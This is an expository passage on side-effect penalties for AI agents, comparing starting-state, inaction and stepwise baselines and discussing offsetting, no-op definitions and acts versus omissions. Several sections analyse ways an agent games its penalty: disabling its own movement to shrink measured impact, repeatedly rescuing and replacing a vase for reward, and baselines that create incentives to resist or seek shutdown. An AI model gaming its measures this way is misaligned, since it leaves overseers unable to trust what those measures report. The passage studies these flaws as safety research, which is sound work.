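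Within the window, the agent has a reason to undo its own effects, so it will close the door if the vase would otherwise break before the window ends. But if the wind takes four steps to reach the vase and the window lasts three, the vase breaks in the next window, whose baseline already includes the break. A rollout at the end of each window would detect this delayed damage. The agent must also finish its plan before starting a new window. If it started one at every step, the open door would become part of the baseline as soon as the agent was outside.

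A limited window still lets an agent rescue a vase and then put it back. Naiff and Goel accept this because undesirable offsetting may do little harm in the short term. They warn that late reversals can undo things other people have come to depend on, which suggests choosing $\tau$ so that the window closes before others are likely to start relying on the change. That could be minutes for an open door and seconds for an edit to a shared document.

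Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested what happens when software undoes an AI agent's change after somebody else has continued working. In one test, an agent edited a text file and a colleague then changed another paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work, while a merge, which compares copies of the file and removes only the agent's edit, preserved it. When the agent and the colleague had edited the same line, the merge program made no change and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

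Here, the saved copy is the starting state. The merged file is closer to the inaction baseline, since the colleague would probably have changed the other paragraph anyway. But even a perfect inaction baseline doesn't always protect later work. In another test, an agent created a database table and somebody added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its earlier state but destroyed the row. Without the agent, neither the table nor the row would have existed, so an agent returning to the inaction baseline would delete both.

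Waghmare and Sufi also tried a guard that cancels the undo if anything has changed since the agent acted. It saved the later work each time but left the agent's change in place. They tested a few hand-built cases, so we can't infer how often such conflicts occur, but the results support Naiff and Goel's warning about late reversals.

### Why the inaction baseline needs a clock

A penalty has the Markov property if the agent can calculate it from the latest step alone. The stepwise penalty has this property, but the penalty with an inaction baseline doesn't, because it also depends on the step count.

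Suppose the belt is longer, so that a vase left on it falls at step 5. The agent has put the vase on the table. The undiscounted absolute penalty is zero at step 4, when the vase in the baseline is still on the belt, and $2/3$ at step 6, when the vase in the baseline has broken. A standard learning method stores one value for "vase on the table", and no single value can be right at both times. Adding a step count to the state solves this, but a world with 100 states and 20-step episodes then has 2,000 states to learn about.

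Vika's suggestion of a fixed baseline drawn at random from the forecast avoids the step count, but it can lead an agent with a truncated penalty to take people's food again. Suppose a customer eats the sushi after a quarter of the episode and every step is equally likely to supply the baseline. The plate is then on the belt in the baseline a quarter of the time, and the customer has eaten it the rest of the time. Letting the customer eat has an expected penalty of $1/4 \times 2/3 = 1/6$ per step. For taking the plate away, the expected penalty is $3/4 \times 2/3 = 1/2$ per step if the penalty is absolute, but zero if it is truncated.

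The other suggestion was a single penalty at the start. Krakovna told a commenter that the agent could calculate this without considering every possible course of events. It could pick a random number of steps, simulate its own policy and the inaction policy for that long, and compare the results.

The Markov property is convenient for learning, but it is also why the stepwise baseline cannot support a duty to clean up. That duty depends on who made the mess, which is a fact about the past. A penalty with the Markov property can depend on that fact only if the designer includes it in the state description.

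### Paying to restrict unused choices

Armstrong argued in another comment to Vika that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict what it can do later. In the red light example, an agent that hasn't yet set off would gain by fitting a brake that automatically stops the car at red lights. The forecast would then end with the pedestrian unharmed, so accelerating would no longer incur the penalty $\lambda H$. The agent would give up almost that much reward to have the brake. Yet without the brake, the agent wouldn't stop once the car was moving.

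This restriction makes the agent behave better. Armstrong's own example involves a restriction that doesn't change what the agent does in the world. A robot earns a reward for pressing a blue button eight steps away. Its attainable utility penalty uses one auxiliary goal, pressing a red button seven steps away, which is worth $p$. The direct route to the blue button passes within three steps of the red button, then leads away until the red button is again seven steps away.

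Each move changes how soon the robot could press the red button, so it adds to the penalty. If we add up the changes without discounting them again, and leave out $\lambda$, the total for the direct route is

$$2p(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7)$$

Now suppose that the robot can first disable its ability to move south for 31 turns, at no other cost. The red button lies to the south, so the robot could not press it for at least 34 turns, wherever it went in the meantime. It pays once for this loss,

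$$p(\gamma^7 - \gamma^{34})$$

and then walks to the blue button without any further penalty. With $\gamma = 0.8$, it pays $0.21p$ instead of $0.60p$. (With $\gamma = 0.99$ the restriction would cost more than it saved, so the incentive depends on the discount.) The robot never intended to press the red button. It takes the same route as before and has the same effect on the buttons, but its measured impact is about a third as large.

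The starting-state and inaction baselines have the same weakness. In both, the comparison robot stays where it began, seven steps from the red button. The real robot could reduce its penalty by making sure it could never reach the button in fewer than seven turns. The cause is therefore the deviation measure, which depends on what the agent could achieve with the actions available to it. If the penalty counted only broken vases, the robot would gain nothing by disabling its own movements.

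One reply is that the example leaves the restriction on the robot's actions out of the state. An agent that maximises a fixed reward over states has no reason to bind its future self, and the inconsistency appears only because the robot's set of actions changes while the state does not. If we include the restriction, "standing here, unable to move south for 31 turns" becomes a separate state, in which trying to move south has the same result as doing nothing. The set of actions then stays the same, and the agent is consistent by the usual definition.

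This reply is correct, but the robot still limits its own actions. Instead of restricting them, it now moves to a state in which some of them don't work. The penalties are the same, so it has the same reason to do this.

A designer could have a separate program calculate the penalty as if the robot still had all its original abilities. This would remove the benefit of disabling a motor in software. But a robot can also limit itself by changing the world, for example by locking a door and throwing away the key. The program can't ignore the locked door, because the penalty is supposed to measure this kind of lost access.

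## How a baseline favours the status quo

A penalty on lost access discourages an agent from permanently locking a door, but may also discourage it from unlocking one that has always been locked. The baseline partly determines how strongly the penalty favours the status quo. But under one simple kind of penalty, the baseline makes no difference, and that case shows where the preference for the status quo comes from.

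### When the baseline cancels out

Let $V(s) = \sum_i w_i V_i(s)$ be the total value of the agent's options in state $s$, added up over all its auxiliary goals. A linear penalty charges the agent for losses and pays it for gains at the same rate, so the penalty at step $t$ is $V(s'_t) - V(s_t)$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the agent's total reward is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Big[r_{\text{task}}(s_t)-\lambda\big(V(s'_t)-V(s_t)\big)\Big]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Big[r_{\text{task}}(s_t)+\lambda V(s_t)\Big]-\lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t V(s'_t)$$

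The baseline appears only in the last sum. If the agent can change neither the baseline nor the length of the episode, this sum is the same for every policy and cannot affect which policy is best. (If chance plays a part, the same holds for expected values.)

The starting-state baseline meets the condition because $s_0$ is fixed. The inaction baseline meets it too because, as *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out, its definition does not depend on the agent's actions. With a linear penalty, both baselines therefore produce the same agent, which behaves as if it had no baseline and earned a bonus of $\lambda V(s_t)$ for keeping options open.

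As we saw, such a bonus leads an agent to take people's food. The table gives the undiscounted penalty per step, before multiplying by $\lambda$, for the plate of sushi on the belt.

| Penalty | Baseline | Customer eats | Agent takes the plate | Agent's gain from taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Starting state | $2/3$ | 0 | $2/3$ |
| Linear | Inaction | 0 | $-2/3$ | $2/3$ |
| Truncated | Starting state | $2/3$ | 0 | $2/3$ |
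| Truncated | Inaction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute | Starting state | $2/3$ | 0 | $2/3$ |
| Absolute | Inaction | 0 | $2/3$ | $-2/3$ |

Under the linear penalty, switching baselines changes both penalties by the same amount, so the agent gains just as much by taking the plate. The baseline matters for the other two because they treat gains and losses differently, and the baseline is the point at which a loss turns into a gain. A truncated penalty is in fact an even mixture of the other two, since

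$$\max(d,0)=\tfrac{1}{2}d+\tfrac{1}{2}|d|$$

Half of the penalty for lost options acts as a bonus for keeping options and doesn't depend on the baseline. The other half pulls the agent towards the baseline, whether it has more options than the baseline or fewer.

The condition about the length of the episode matters when the agent can be shut down. Suppose a vase has broken, so that $V = 1/3$, and it would have broken without the agent too. With a linear penalty, the penalty term adds $\lambda/3$ to the agent's total reward at each further step if there is no baseline, $0$ with the inaction baseline, and $-2\lambda/3$ with the starting-state baseline. If shutdown ends both rewards and penalties, an agent with no baseline has a reason to stay on, and one with the starting-state baseline has a reason to get itself shut down.

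### When the baseline moves with the agent

The stepwise baseline depends on what the agent has done, so the argument above does not cover it. In a static world, where nothing changes unless the agent acts, doing nothing would have left the previous state as it was, and $s'_t = s_{t-1}$. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel, as they did for penalties based on a distance from the starting state, and the linear penalties add up to

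$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big[V(s_{t-1})-V(s_t)\big]=V(s_0)-V(s_n)$$

If the agent discounts and the episode never ends, the total becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[V(s_{t-1})-V(s_t)\big]=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[V(s_0)-V(s_t)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the starting-state penalty multiplied by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a stepwise penalty with $\lambda = 100$ gives the same behaviour as a starting-state penalty with $\lambda = 1$.

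In a changing world, an agent can exploit a linear stepwise penalty that compares only the next states. It receives a reward of $2\lambda/3$ for rescuing the vase from the belt, because the vase would otherwise have fallen, and incurs no penalty for putting it back. It can repeat this every two steps indefinitely.

Inaction rollouts close the loophole. If $RV$ is the rollout value of all the agent's options together, and the world is deterministic, the penalties over an endless episode add up to

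$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[RV(s'_t)-RV(s_t)\big]=RV(s_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t V(s_t)$$

$RV(s_0)$ is $(1-\gamma)$ times the discounted value of the options in a world where the agent never acts. The total is therefore the inaction penalty multiplied by $1-\gamma$. So under a linear penalty, once the designer has adjusted $\lambda$, the agent behaves the same way with all three baselines and takes the sushi.

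Interference is one reason not to use a linear penalty. Another is that a linear penalty lets a gain in one option offset the loss of another. Krakovna and colleagues (2019) made this point about empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over future states. If the agent replaced the sushi on the belt with a vase, its empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty on lost empowerment would miss the destroyed sushi. Counting losses without subtracting gains prevents this, but the designer must then choose a baseline for measuring each loss.

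### What each baseline protects

Suppose a lake is clean when an agent starts work, but a factory upstream is about to pollute it. On its first day, the agent digs a channel that slowly drains a marsh beside the lake. Some months later, the landscape is different in each of the three baselines.

| Baseline | Lake | Marsh | Status quo it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Clean | Wet | The arrangement the agent found |
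| Inaction | Polluted | Wet | The course of events without the agent |
| Stepwise | Polluted | Draining | The course now under way, including what the agent set in motion |

Turner and colleagues identify the assumption behind each baseline, which helps us judge when each kind of protection is justified. The starting-state baseline is justified for the lake if people were content with it clean. The inaction baseline is justified only if the processes already under way serve people's goals, which is true of a sushi belt but doubtful of a leaking factory. The stepwise baseline relies on people adapting to what the agent does. That may be reasonable once a farmer has planted the drained marsh, but until then the baseline protects the agent's own mistake.

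Suppose the agent could clean the polluted lake as a by-product of its task, without extra effort. With the inaction or stepwise baseline, an absolute penalty discourages this, just as it discouraged the chemical plant from capturing carbon dioxide. A truncated penalty neither encourages nor discourages it.

But a truncated penalty is indifferent only to improvements that cost nobody anything. Let $x$ be the water level on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose sailing on the lake is worth $x$ while grazing cattle on its shore is worth $1-x$. If the level in the baseline is $x_0$, the truncated penalty is

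$$\max(x_0-x,0)+\max(x-x_0,0)=|x-x_0|$$

The agent incurs a penalty for changing the water level in either direction, just as it would under an absolute penalty on the level itself. Most real improvements help some goals and hinder others, so truncated penalties discourage change more than their formula suggests.

### The pull towards inaction

An agent can also incur a penalty for changes that are neither good nor bad, such as the shifts in weather that its ordinary movements cause in a chaotic environment. Lindner and colleagues argue that this encourages the agent to do nothing under the stepwise baseline as well as the inaction baseline.

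Suppose 1,000 auxiliary goals depend on the weather on particular future days, and each has an even chance of being achievable. If walking across a field reshuffles the weather, about 250 goals become achievable and about 250 stop being achievable. Under a linear penalty, these changes cancel. A truncated penalty counts only the losses and comes to about 250, while an absolute penalty counts both gains and losses and comes to about 500.

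If ten other goals need a vase, breaking it adds only 10 to the unweighted penalty. Under the absolute penalty, the designer must set $\lambda$ below $G/500$ for the agent to walk for a task reward of $G$. The weighted penalty for breaking the vase is then less than $G/50$, so the agent will break it for a small fraction of the reward it needs for a walk.

Lindner and colleagues add that the problem is serious only if typical actions, such as moving, have these effects. If the environment is highly sensitive only to something like firing a weapon, a large penalty for that action barely interferes with normal work.

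Better forecasting strengthens the pull toward the status quo. An agent with a poor weather model gives each goal a 50% chance whether it walks or stands still, so it incurs no penalty. An agent that can predict exactly which days will turn rainy incurs the full penalty. Making the agent a worse forecaster is a poor remedy, because the agent also has to foresee real damage.

The designer could instead describe the world more coarsely. An agent forecasting online sales, for example, doesn't need to model every customer. But Lindner and colleagues point out that chaotic effects such as the weather can still show up in coarse descriptions. They also note that an advanced agent may do better by refining its own description, in which case the designer would no longer control the level of detail.

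They see the deviation measure as the core of the problem, because it must count a hurricane but not a changed breeze. In their example, a chemical plant's controller is penalised for the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces more waste that is harmless. Adjusting the penalty's weight, $\lambda$, doesn't help, because a high weight keeps the plant shut and a lower one risks the toxic reaction.

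Another remedy is to compare the probability of each state given the agent's actions with its probability given the baseline actions, averaging over every disturbance that does not come from the agent. Lindner and colleagues propose this, following an earlier suggestion by Armstrong and Levinstein, but in 2021 they knew of nobody who had built such a penalty. In the weather example, both probabilities are 50%, so the penalty disappears. The change would also help the agent that wanted to keep a human out of a room to protect a vase. If this agent stands still, the vase has a 90% chance of surviving under both its actions and the baseline, so there is no penalty to avoid.

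This method's weakness is that equal probabilities can hide harm, as they did for the two medical treatments with the same survival rate.

### Applying the reversal test

We have seen that baselines favour the status quo, but not whether this is a mistake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Its evidence includes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep it and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the less reliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

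The reversal test applies when somebody thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. We ask whether changing it in the other direction would also be bad. If they think it would, they have to explain why the present value is better than those on either side of it. Few values of a quantity are local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

An absolute penalty treats the baseline as a local optimum for every goal, because the penalty is zero there and rises in both directions. The truncated penalty on the water level does the same. An agent switched on in spring would try to keep the lake high, while the same agent switched on in autumn would try to keep it low. The penalty fails the test unless the designer can explain why each level was best on the day it became the baseline.

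Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, which distinguishes the current value of a quantity from whatever follows if nobody intervenes. Either could be called the status quo. In their example, poison enters a town's water and will slightly damage everyone's intelligence, but a safe and permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage. Years after the town uses the therapy, the poison fades, and the townspeople will become more intelligent than they ever were unless somebody intervenes. Bostrom and Ord expect readers to agree that the town should use the therapy and that adding more poison later would be absurd.

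Suppose an agent makes both decisions under an absolute penalty based on the town's intelligence, which starts at 100. The poison subtracts 10 and the therapy adds 10. The table shows which choice has the lower penalty.

| Baseline | Poison arrives | Poison fades after the therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Give the therapy (baseline 100) | Add poison (baseline 100) |
| Inaction | Withhold the therapy (baseline 90) | Add poison (baseline 100) |
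| Stepwise | Withhold the therapy (baseline 90) | Leave the water alone (baseline 110) |

No baseline gets both decisions right. A truncated penalty does better because it never favours the wrong choice here, but it often favours neither choice. It favours the therapy only with the starting-state baseline, and favours not adding poison only with the stepwise baseline.

### Reasons to favour the status quo

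Bostrom and Ord accept that defenders of the status quo can sometimes justify their position against the reversal test. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought. It suits quantities that vary continuously, such as a water level, better than all-or-nothing cases, such as whether a vase is whole or broken.

One good reply is that making a change is itself a burden. Bostrom and Ord say, for example, that the United States might be right to keep its customary units even though few people doubt that the metric system is better. But they stress that the burden of changing occurs once, while the benefits may be permanent.

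This reply supports the stepwise baseline much better than the others. Suppose a change brings a benefit of $b$ at every step from now on and has a deviation of $d$. A stepwise penalty applies once, so the change is worthwhile if

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma}>\lambda d$$

With the other two baselines, the penalty may apply at every step, in which case the change is worthwhile only if $b > \lambda d$. When $\gamma = 0.99$, this threshold for $b$ is a hundred times as high as it is with a one-time penalty. A penalty that continues indefinitely is hard to justify as a penalty for the transition itself.

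Another reply is that the existing arrangement may contain evidence about what is good. Bostrom and Ord think the human ratio of heart size to body size is probably a local optimum, because natural selection would have removed worse ones. This argument works only if the selecting process had time to find a good value, operated in circumstances like today's, and favoured what we care about. A lake that happens to be low in autumn doesn't meet these conditions, but a well-kept kitchen meets them fairly well, which is also why an agent can infer preferences from the kitchen's starting state.

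A selection effect also shapes which decisions people face. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* (2017), an essay on strategy for the effective altruism movement, observes that it is easy to dye a white cloth black but hard to make it white again. People usually face a choice between two such states only while they are in the one that is easy to leave. The essay concludes that we will less often consider changes that are easier to undo than to make. If so, measuring losses from the present state will identify many irreversible mistakes, even if the present is not special.

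None of these replies justifies a fixed penalty in every case, so a designer might prefer an agent that asks, and that preserves the status quo only until it gets an answer. Lindner and colleagues suggest treating a high penalty as a sign that the designer should give feedback, particularly where the penalty conflicts with the task reward.

### Comparing acts without a baseline

The remaining argument for the status quo is that change is risky. Bostrom and Ord answer that change can bring unexpected gains as well as losses, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses outweigh the expected gains. But an act's irreversibility is a further reason for caution if the decision-maker expects to learn more.

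Economists in the 1970s analysed irreversibility without using a baseline. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and a separate paper by Henry that year introduced the concept later called quasi-option value. The OECD describes quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out a version with two periods. Somebody can preserve a valley now ($x_1 = 0$) or develop it ($x_1 = 1$). Preserving it leaves both choices open in the second period, while development is permanent, so $x_1 = 1$ forces $x_2 = 1$. An unknown factor $\theta$, such as the value of the valley's wildlife, becomes known between the periods. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the payoffs in the two periods, preserving the valley is worth

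$$U_{\text{learn}}=u_1(0)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_2}u_2(0,x_2,\theta)\Big]$$

to somebody who expects to learn $\theta$ before choosing again, and

$$U_{\text{no learn}}=u_1(0)+\max_{x_2}\mathbb{E}\big[u_2(0,x_2,\theta)\big]$$

to somebody who does not. The quasi-option value is $U_{\text{learn}}-U_{\text{no learn}}$. It is never negative, because the person who learns $\theta$ can always ignore it.

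In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays 4 or 0 with equal probability. Starting now is worth $-1+2=1$. Waiting for a period multiplies everything by a discount factor $\beta$, so starting later without learning anything is worth $\beta$. Somebody who learns the payoff first will go ahead only if it is 4, which is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(-1+4)=1.5\beta$$

The quasi-option value is therefore $0.5\beta$. If $\beta = 0.9$, waiting is worth 1.35 and is the better choice. If $\beta = 0.5$, waiting is worth 0.75, and the decision-maker should commit now even though the project is irreversible.

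The method compares all the available acts, including waiting, so it can favour intervention. Suppose a newly arrived plant will become impossible to remove within a year and is equally likely to turn out to be worth 2 or $-2$. Leaving it alone is worth 0 on average. If we remove it now and can replant it later for free, we will replant only if it proves useful, so removal is worth 1 on average, before subtracting its cost. Removing the plant keeps our options open, but with the inaction baseline, a truncated penalty gives the agent no reason to remove it, and an absolute penalty may discourage removal.

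Quasi-option value depends on learning. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* points out that the ability to change course is worthless if nothing will ever reduce the uncertainty. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists generally recognised, but fails, even with learning, when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

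The method also requires a lot of information. The decision-maker needs a list of possible acts, the payoff of each under every value of $\theta$, the probabilities of those values, and a forecast of what they will learn and when. They must also know which acts close off which later choices. This is not always obvious because, as Sunstein (2008) remarks in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, time is linear, so any loss is in a sense irreversible.

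A designer who needs a side-effect penalty usually lacks the most important item on this list, the true payoffs. Suppose the designer substitutes a set of guesses, in which goal $i$ is the correct one with probability $w_i$ and the agent will find out which after its next action. Then the expected value of being in state $s$ is

$$\sum_i w_i V_i(s)=V(s)$$

This is the same linear bonus for keeping options, and it leads the agent to take the sushi in case somebody wants it later. An economist would avoid this by including the customer's enjoyment of the meal in the payoffs. Under the inaction baseline, the agent leaves the plate alone without that information, because the baseline has a built-in assumption that whatever would have happened anyway is acceptable.

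## Deciding what counts as doing nothing

What would have happened anyway depends on what the designer counts as doing nothing. This choice affects the inaction baseline, the stepwise baseline and inaction rollouts, but not the starting-state baseline.

In a gridworld, the no-op is the move that leaves the agent in its cell. An agent that drives a car or manages an email account may have no such action, and the designer then has to choose what counts as doing nothing.

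### A car on a winding road

Krakovna and colleagues defined the no-op in 2019 as an action with the same effect as turning the agent off for one time step. They also described a case where this definition works badly. An agent drives along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point leads to a crash. If the agent spills coffee in the car, it incurs no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee too.

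Suppose ten auxiliary goals need a working car, and an eleventh also needs a full cup. Each goal is worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 otherwise. The table gives the penalty at one bend, before multiplying by $\lambda$, when the agent compares only next states.

| What the agent does | Goals left | No-op baseline, truncated | No-op baseline, absolute | Lane-following baseline, truncated or absolute |
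|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lets go of the wheel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Steers carefully | 11 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Steers and spills the coffee | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With the no-op baseline, a truncated penalty is the same whether or not the coffee spills. An absolute penalty is worse. It is 11 for careful steering but only 10 if the coffee spills, because the spill makes the car slightly more like a wreck. Letting go of the wheel incurs no penalty. Over fifty bends, a careful driver would accumulate a penalty of $550\lambda$.

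Rollouts don't solve this. In a forecast where nobody steers, the car crashes at the next bend whatever the agent does at this one. If the bends are one step apart and $\gamma = 0.99$, the absolute penalties for careful steering and for spilling the coffee shrink to 0.11 and 0.10. These penalties are small enough for the agent to drive, but it still does slightly better by spilling the coffee.

Lindner and colleagues point out that inaction is safe for a cleaning robot but can be disastrous in any task that needs continuous control. Starting the comparison earlier helps only sometimes. If the car was parked when the agent took over, it stays parked in the inaction baseline, but if the agent took the wheel from a human on a highway, the car crashes. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an expert could design a policy known to be safe, as in the last column of the table, but this takes time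 and isn't always feasible, and they regard it as an open problem. Krakovna and colleagues had also suggested a policy of following the road, but noted that such a policy is hard to define without referring to the task.

In a comment on Vika's 2020 post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using its choice in each state as the inaction. The baseline would then reflect what normally should happen, and the penalised agent would be improving on the simple policy. This saves the expert some work, but any damage the simple policy usually does goes unpenalised. If the simple policy clips wing mirrors when driving in narrow streets, the penalty won't discourage the agent from clipping them too.

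Switching a system off can also differ from having it send no command, because some vehicles brake when their computer loses power. The table shows how much the choice matters for a delivery van that is halfway along the same road with a cup of coffee on board.

| What counts as doing nothing | What happens to the van in the comparison | Does spilling the coffee add a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending no command | It runs off the road | No |
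| Being off for one step | It crashes, or brakes if it has a fail-safe | Only if it stops safely |
| Never having been switched on | Somebody else drives it, or it stays at the depot | Only if the coffee would have been there anyway |
| Following a known safe policy | It stays in its lane | Yes |
| Doing what people expected | It drives as it usually does | Yes, unless it usually spills coffee |
| Handing over to a human | The human steers, if ready | Only if the human is ready |

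### A start signal that fails

The third row of the table comes from Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper that later work usually cites with the date 2017. They wanted to compare the world with one in which nobody had managed to turn the agent on. To give this a definite meaning, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through something noisy, such as an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call it $X$ if the signal gets through and the agent starts, and $\neg X$ if the gas blocks it. The agent has a low impact if the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$. One of their penalties is the largest difference in probability for any coarse description $w$ of the world:

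$$R = \max_{w} \big| P(w \mid X) - P(w \mid \neg X) \big|$$

The chance of failure has to be above zero because of how conditional probability works:

$$P(w \mid \neg X) = \frac{P(w \text{ and } \neg X)}{P(\neg X)}$$

If the agent were certain to start, this fraction would be zero divided by zero. Any positive chance $\varepsilon$ that the start fails avoids the problem, and its size doesn't matter because it cancels. If a vase breaks in a tenth of the worlds where the start fails, the fraction is $0.1\varepsilon/\varepsilon = 0.1$. The designers can therefore make failure extremely unlikely and still have a baseline.

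A conditional probability reflects evidence as well as causes. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge this and say that a designer interested only in what $X$ causes might prefer a different kind of supposition. Suppose one day in ten is very hot, and the gas is ten times as likely to block the signal in the heat. Then the chance that the day was hot is about 53% given a failed start, but only about 10% given a successful one. The agent can't influence the weather, but it could lower its penalty by causing things that usually happen on hot days, such as high ice cream sales. The noise in the wire must therefore be unrelated to anything else in the comparison.

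Making $\varepsilon$ tiny also creates a problem with how people might react when the agent fails to start. The forum post *Humans get different counterfactuals* describes two possibilities. People might decide that such an improbable event proves all their models wrong, and behave wildly. Or they might be embarrassed and turn the agent on again. Neither reaction gives a sensible picture of a world without the agent. The second is particularly bad for safety, because the penalty then compares the agent with a copy of itself that started a few minutes later, and hardly counts any damage that the copy would also do.

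The post's remedy is to add an earlier point of failure, $Y$, which lets the signal through 99% of the time. People see only that the agent hasn't started and cannot tell which stage blocked the signal. They should conclude that it was almost certainly the first:

$$P(\neg Y \mid \neg Y \text{ or } \neg X) \approx 1 - 100\varepsilon$$

With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this is 99.99%. A failure that happens one time in a hundred doesn't make anyone doubt their view of the world, and it is common enough to plan for. The designers could commit in advance not to retry immediately. The agent still uses $\neg X$ as its baseline, and in that world people behave as if the ordinary failure had occurred.

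This deals with the wild reaction, but it makes the baseline depend on the designers' plans. If they plan to retry after a month, the baseline includes the agent from then on. If they plan to hire a person for the job, the baseline contains most of the task's consequences, so the agent has less reason to undo them.

Lindner and colleagues note that standing idle is also different from never having run, since an agent's mere presence can affect what happens. People walk around a robot that stands in a corridor, and they may wait for it to do a job they would otherwise have done themselves. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the agent in a box so that people cannot see whether it is active. Only the agent's decisions would then have a visible impact.

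Marklund and colleagues add a separate table of transition probabilities, $P_\emptyset$, to the model instead of using a start signal. This table describes how the world changes when nobody deploys the agent, so "no agent" is not an action the agent could take. Their baseline value is the expected return when the world starts in its present state and follows $P_\emptyset$.

Knocking over one vase puts an agent below the baseline value, so the definition of a catastrophe also uses a much lower reference point, the orthogonal value, which is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the baseline value is 100 and the orthogonal value is 20, an agent that achieves 96 has destroyed 4 of the 80 points between them, or 5%. This works well for a theorist who can write down $P_\emptyset$. An agent that learns from its own experience would struggle to estimate it, because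 it never sees the world without itself.

### What other drivers were expected to do

In a discussion with Krakovna about what people experience as impact, Rohin Shah gave the example of other drivers. The stepwise baseline would compare every other driver with one who has just fallen into a coma. Those comatose drivers would cause accidents and traffic jams, so by this measure other drivers have a huge impact on us merely by continuing to drive. Shah thought it more natural to compare what drivers do with what we expected them to do. Normal driving then has almost no impact, while passing out at the wheel has a large one.

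Krakovna agreed that the stepwise baseline was probably not the final answer, and pointed out that the inaction baseline would compare the driver with one who never left the garage. Shah doubted that this was any better. A reinforcement learning episode has an obvious start, but it is unclear when a person's inaction should begin. The roads would also always be empty in that comparison, so we would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 mph.

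Krakovna mainly replied that an expectation is also a counterfactual, and that it requires a lot of subjective information from people. People may not have a single expectation. For example, someone surprised by another person's behaviour may also feel that they should have seen it coming. Shah accepted that there was no clear way to code his baseline, and suggested that perhaps no natural baseline exists.

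He had offered the baseline of expectations as an account of people's feelings. It would be a poor basis for a penalty because it works only while people expect good behaviour. If a delivery van spills coffee every morning, people will come to expect it, and by the second week the spills will go unpenalised.

A baseline can describe either what happens by default or what ought to happen. Krakovna defends using the default because it needs less human input. The commenter who had questioned her on this in 2020 still objected that killing someone by not acting feels different from merely not acting. She replied that some of this feeling comes from the word "killing", which already implies responsibility, and suggested thinking instead of "someone dying while you are doing nothing".

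Lindner and colleagues, on the other hand, say that the baseline should represent a safe policy. A cleaning robot's default is safe, so there is no conflict. On the winding road, the default leads to a crash, and a designer who replaces it with lane-following is judging how a car ought to behave. Some judgement of this kind seems hard to avoid wherever an agent is in continuous control, and the designer who makes it gives up part of the generality that made the default attractive.

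### Counting the ways an agent could have moved

Philosophers have looked for a way to separate acts from omissions without relying on anyone's expectations or standards. Jonathan Bennett proposed one in lectures published in 1981 and developed it in a 1995 book. Woollard's *Most Ways I could Move* explains it with two of Bennett's cases. In Push, a vehicle stands at the top of a slope that ends in a cliff, and someone pushes it over. In Stayback, the vehicle is already rolling, and someone could stop it by putting a rock in its path but doesn't.

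Under Bennett's test, a fact about somebody's conduct is positive if most of the ways they could have moved would have made it false, and negative if most would have made it true. In Push, few of the ways the person could have moved involve pushing the vehicle, so its destruction results from an action. In Stayback, most of the ways they could have moved don't involve placing the rock, so the vehicle's destruction results from an omission.

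We can apply Bennett's test to a gridworld robot that can move in four directions or stay where it is. Suppose that only moving left would rescue a vase from the belt. "The robot didn't rescue the vase" is true for four of its five options, so the loss of the vase results from an omission, as we would expect. But "the robot stayed where it was" is true for only one of the five, so by this test it is as positive a fact as "the robot moved left".

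Critics of Bennett have used similar cases, in which something happens only if a person keeps still. Woollard thinks an approach like Bennett's can answer them. But a designer setting a baseline needs to identify one move as the no-op, and the test only sorts outcomes into those an agent brought about and those it let happen.

The count also depends on which movements we list. Woollard mentions an almost paralysed man who can only leave his finger where it is, press it down, or press it further down. Either press sets off a button that calls a nurse. Since two of his three possible movements call her, the test seems to classify calling the nurse as an omission. Woollard responds that we should take more care over which movements count as possible.

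With continuous movements, the classification can depend on whether we describe the same movements by depth or by force. Suppose the man can press to any depth up to 1 cm, and the button responds beyond 0.6 cm. He then calls the nurse at 40% of the possible depths, which makes calling her an action. If the force he needs grows with the square of the depth, the button responds beyond 36% of the maximum force. He then calls the nurse at 64% of the possible forces, which makes calling her an omission.

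Woollard takes this kind of objection seriously because, if we cannot compare the sizes of sets of movements, "most" has no meaning and Bennett's account fails from the start. According to Woollard, Bennett's method can make one set both larger and smaller than another. Woollard proposes a mathematical measure to replace it. Even if that measure is right for human bodies, it doesn't obviously apply to a list of software commands that an engineer drew up for convenience.

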